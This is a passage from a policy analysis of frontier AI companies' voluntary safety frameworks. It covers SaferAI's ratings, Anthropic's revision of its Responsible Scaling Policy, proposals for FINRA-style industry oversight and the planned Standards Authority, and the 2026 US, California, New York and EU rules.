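Google DeepMind is the only company known to have replied to its rating. A spokesperson told TIME in July 2025 that the two reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts", which is true of SaferAI's method. Campos answered that the company does some good safety research but makes few solid commitments in its policies. He also called its release of the Gemini 2.5 model without safety information an "egregious failure". Google DeepMind's objection is a good reason not to read its 20% rating as a measure of how carefully the company works. It is a weaker defence of the framework, because outsiders can't hold a company to efforts it hasn't promised to continue. Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME.

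Ratings depend heavily on the criteria used, so a percentage makes sense only alongside them. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies*, an older assessment based on a UK government list of good practices, gave Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48%. SaferAI now rates Meta one point above Google DeepMind.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, sets out seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators to make them concrete. The rubric separately assesses whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders could tell. A company might do well on the first and badly on the other two.

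SaferAI's scores mostly measure what a framework's text promises, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this. A company could define its thresholds clearly, set them too high to catch a dangerous model, and still score well. It could earn marks for promising an outside audit and then hire an auditor without the necessary expertise. It could also break its promises. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. Conversely, a careful company that writes little down will score badly. Stelling and colleagues say outsiders can't distinguish these cases without independent audits.

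### What low scores say about the workstream

SaferAI has never graded the Forum's briefs, so a low score for a member doesn't show that the guidance is bad. The company may have ignored good advice. Several members' frameworks also predate the Forum's more detailed reports of mid-2025, so that advice came too late to affect them.

The scores count more against the idea that following the guidance is enough. SaferAI gave scores of 18% to 34% to the five Forum members whose frameworks had all nine of METR's common elements. A company can evidently include every expected part of a framework while committing to rather little in each. For example, Amazon, which scored 25%, used the Forum's work to explain how to measure uplift, but neither Amazon nor the Forum settled how much uplift is too much.

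Some of the lowest scores are also in areas where the Forum's own text is loosest. All 12 companies score 0% for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, and the Forum's guidance on third-party assessment lets a company keep critical findings private. SaferAI found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, much as the Forum's 2024 brief does for disclosure and oversight. The brief may not have caused this vagueness, since it drew on members' existing frameworks.

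A fairer test would score the same company before and after it had the Forum's detailed advice. SaferAI says it will keep its method fixed from now on, which should make this comparison possible. The only case so far is Google DeepMind, which revised its framework in September 2025, three months after the Forum's report on thresholds. Its overall score stayed at 20%, but SaferAI marked it down for defining its thresholds less precisely than before.

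## Whether frameworks work without enforcement

A company can loosen its own framework whenever it likes, and critics argue that it will do so as soon as keeping the promise becomes expensive. Suppose the company in the earlier example must decide whether to delay its model until it has a monitor that works. Delay would cost it C in lost customers and investment. Releasing the model anyway would cost it R in reputation and, if some authority can impose a penalty F, an expected pF, where p is the chance of having to pay. A company that considers only its own interests will delay when

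C < R + pF

A voluntary framework carries no formal penalty, so a company's only incentive to comply is to protect its reputation. Competition makes compliance more costly, because a rival may take the company's customers. A company can also limit the damage to its reputation by rewriting the framework before departing from it, because it can then say that it broke no promise. The safeguard is therefore weakest when it matters most, when several companies are racing to release dangerous models.

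In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Thomas (2026) makes a similar argument and says that OpenAI responded to competition by spending less time on safety tests. Thomas is criticizing voluntary self-regulation across the industry, not the Forum's guidance. The argument is about incentives, but companies have staff and directors who care about more than revenue, so it needs checking against what companies have done.

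### Anthropic rewrites its promise

Anthropic is the most important test, because it published the first framework and gets the highest ratings. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
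|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Don't train or deploy the model | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Protection from theft by hostile states | Planned as a requirement for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| First threshold for automated AI research | A model that can do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher | A model that can fit two years of AI progress into one |
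| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was a collective action problem. In version 3.0, it argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund describe a second reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold,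 because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

The remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic's own protections are worse. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. Critics expect voluntary promises to fail in that situation, and Anthropic no longer makes one for it. Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this is much weaker than a promise to pause.

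Anthropic's old promise was conditional. Williams and Freund explain that a footnote in the second version of the policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. They see the change partly as a new starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could relax them if others were careless, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if others are careful. Few readers seem to have understood the old policy as conditional. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that the old text was clearly presented as unconditional and that Anthropic employees had never described it otherwise. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

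The threshold for automated AI research is the most awkward part for Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold, along with Anthropic's duty to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of a model that crossed it. Anthropic had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, though, and its new risk reports may cover much of what that case would have covered. Still, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold to improve it or because its models were about to cross it.

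Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the update, but they came to think it was better than keeping a promise Anthropic wouldn't follow. They value the risk reports, which also cover some models Anthropic uses only internally, but note that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Version 3.2 later let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index is more critical and asks Anthropic to reverse the changes. Version 3.4, issued in July 2026, still has the appendix that ties Anthropic's promises to competitors.

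The case supports a narrower form of the enforcement argument. By Anthropic's own account, competition led it to change its promise before anyone had tested that promise. But Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had, and it credits earlier versions of the policy with pushing it to build them. Unenforced promises seem able to make a company spend money and effort on safety, but there is much less reason to think they can make it stop development.

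Anthropic may differ from other companies mainly in how openly it explained itself. Axios reported that the Summer 2026 index found the largest companies weakening key safety commitments before governments had put a lasting alternative in place.

### A late safety report at Google

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its first safety document for the model, a short model card, until about three weeks later. In August, TIME reported that 60 UK parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting those commitments.

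Both sides had a case, because the Seoul text calls for companies to be open about how they carry out their commitments but doesn't set a deadline for publishing test results or specify whether an experimental release counts. With no regulator or court to settle what the promise meant, the dispute could go no further than a letter from the parliamentarians and a denial from Google.

### What a self-regulatory organisation would add

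Thomas proposes turning the Forum into a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes binding rules under government supervision. The proposed model is FINRA, which regulates more than 3,000 US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA examines its members, investigates suspected violations, and can fine them or expel them from the business. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's budget is $1.3 billion, more than 400 times the Forum's operating revenue in 2025.

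Thomas says the Forum lacks three features of such a body: statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight.

If the company in the earlier example crossed the biological threshold and released its model without finishing the required tests, the Forum would have no power to respond under its current guidance. With statutory authority from Congress, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company, which would make F greater than zero. A statute would also protect rival companies from antitrust claims when they agree on common safety rules.

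Mandatory membership would reduce what a company loses by delaying, because its competitors would have to pass the same tests and could not avoid the rules by staying outside the Forum, as xAI does, or by leaving it. Thomas proposes basing the membership criteria on computing power, revenue and research spending, so that they cover the leading developers but not small ones. The rules would still not apply to a foreign developer that stayed out of the US market.

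Government oversight addresses the complaint that the firms write their own rules. Under Thomas's proposal, a new federal agency would approve the Forum's rules, vet its independent directors and have the final say on enforcement. It could also sue a company if the Forum failed to act. This would be a big change for the Forum, whose directors all work for the companies that fund it, though Thomas would still give every member a seat on the board. The SEC requires a majority of independent directors at the bodies it supervises, but Thomas asks only for a "balance" on the AI board.

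The proposal also addresses the worry that law moves too slowly for AI. Minor changes, such as replacing an outdated test, would take effect immediately unless the agency suspended them, and larger ones would take months.

Thomas uses finance as a model but also cites two warnings from it: a 1994 trading scandal, after which the SEC required more diverse boards, and Bernie Madoff's fraud, after which FINRA created an office for whistleblowers. An AI body might have only a dozen members, so each would be easier to watch but would also have far more influence over the body. Thomas thinks incumbents would gain little from writing rules to exclude newcomers, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build.

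Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive US think tank, in September 2026, Graham Steele argued that financial crises show why AI self-regulation must not replace a broader regulatory framework. Thomas's plan partly addresses this concern because it includes a public regulator, but a self-regulatory body with no agency overseeing it would not.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, accept that a FINRA-style body could be reasonable but worry about who pays for it. Their closest comparison is with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. They set several conditions:

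- Only money from outside the industry should pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies could pay for shared testing tools.
- Independent institutions should run the tests, with guaranteed access to models, including ones a company uses only internally.
- Companies should commit their money and access together for several years, so that they can't quietly withdraw either.
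- The body should decide how to handle secret findings before it makes any, because it will learn things that foreign spies want.
- It should certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, since a single test result soon goes out of date.
- Allied governments and public interest groups should have seats.

The Forum's workstream fails the first condition. Thomas's version would probably fail it too, since AI companies' fees would fund it and staff on loan from those companies would help write the audit rules. Thomas wants people with industry knowledge to help write the rules, while Nguyen and colleagues want that knowledge to go into the tools. Their approach deals better with the conflict of interest, but it needs a funder that can afford to hire people whom AI companies also want, and they don't name one.

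Both designs still need clearer thresholds, since a regulator can't fairly fine a company for crossing a threshold that nobody has defined. But an enforcement body would have a strong reason to define them.

The leaders of three Forum members now favour stronger oversight than the Forum provides. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency with the power to block releases from its first day. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis prefers an industry-funded body under federal supervision, whose reviews would start out voluntary and could become a condition of selling in the US. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes a US-led international forum that certifies companies and countries.

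### The planned Standards Authority

In September 2026, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or in early 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI had already confirmed that the three companies were working on a body modelled on FINRA.

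Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal supervision. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn summarizes The Information's story in detail in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. By this account, the White House drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

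SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body. They had not settled membership either, and the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. FINRA works because it has such powers, so the comparison between the two is so far mostly about who pays and who writes the rules.

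SAFA's tasks overlap heavily with the Forum's, especially in outside assessment and putting voluntary commitments into practice. According to 李, SAFA differs in that it would have more power to carry out its standards and could take part directly in testing. The reports don't describe a formal link between the two bodies. If SAFA defines adequate tests and accredits auditors, it would take over the work that the Forum's guidance left unfinished, and the Forum might keep only research and information sharing.

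One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that such bodies solve the problem, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had accused the leading US labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. Cohere competes with them and has the lowest-rated framework, so Gomez has an interest here too. But outsiders would have good reason to worry about a body that three companies control and that decides which rivals must pass its tests. The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December 2026.

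### What now binds the companies

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, covers the task force's meeting with the six companies. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January.

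The accord covers two companies outside the Forum, but not Microsoft or Amazon. It also includes the two companies whose chiefs had opposed the federal plan, perhaps because it requires less of them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". Compliance with the deadline is at least easy to check, unlike compliance with most of the Forum's advice on third-party assessment. But the deadline comes before SAFA has accredited any auditors, so the companies will have to judge who is qualified.

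Three laws go further.

| | Applies from | What it requires | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

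Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers to put advanced models through federal testing before release.

California's law addresses part of the criticism. A large developer that ignores its published framework now breaks the law. It must also publish a safety report by the time it releases a new frontier model, a requirement that would have resolved most of the dispute over Gemini. But the developer still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic published both when it dropped its promise to pause, so a rule like this would not have prevented the change. Anthropic also meets its statutory duties through a separate compliance framework, so the Responsible Scaling Policy may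 not be the document a court would enforce.

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is less than an hour's revenue, while the EU's is $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. The California fine probably matters most for its effect on reputation, because a court finding that a company broke its own safety rules is more damaging than a critic's accusation.

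The EU comes closest to what the critics want. Independent experts drafted its code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable, and they must normally bring in outside evaluators. The company still makes the first judgement, but the European Commission can demand information, test the model and order restrictions on it. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

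Williams and Freund say that company frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws. The clearest influence was on format, since lawmakers could require a document that the leading companies had already shown they could write. That is an achievement for voluntary frameworks, though the format is older than the Forum's guidance. California's law also inherited the format's main weakness, because it enforces whatever the company has chosen to promise. The EU had to add an outside standard and a regulator to overcome that weakness, and it has had the power to impose fines for only four months.
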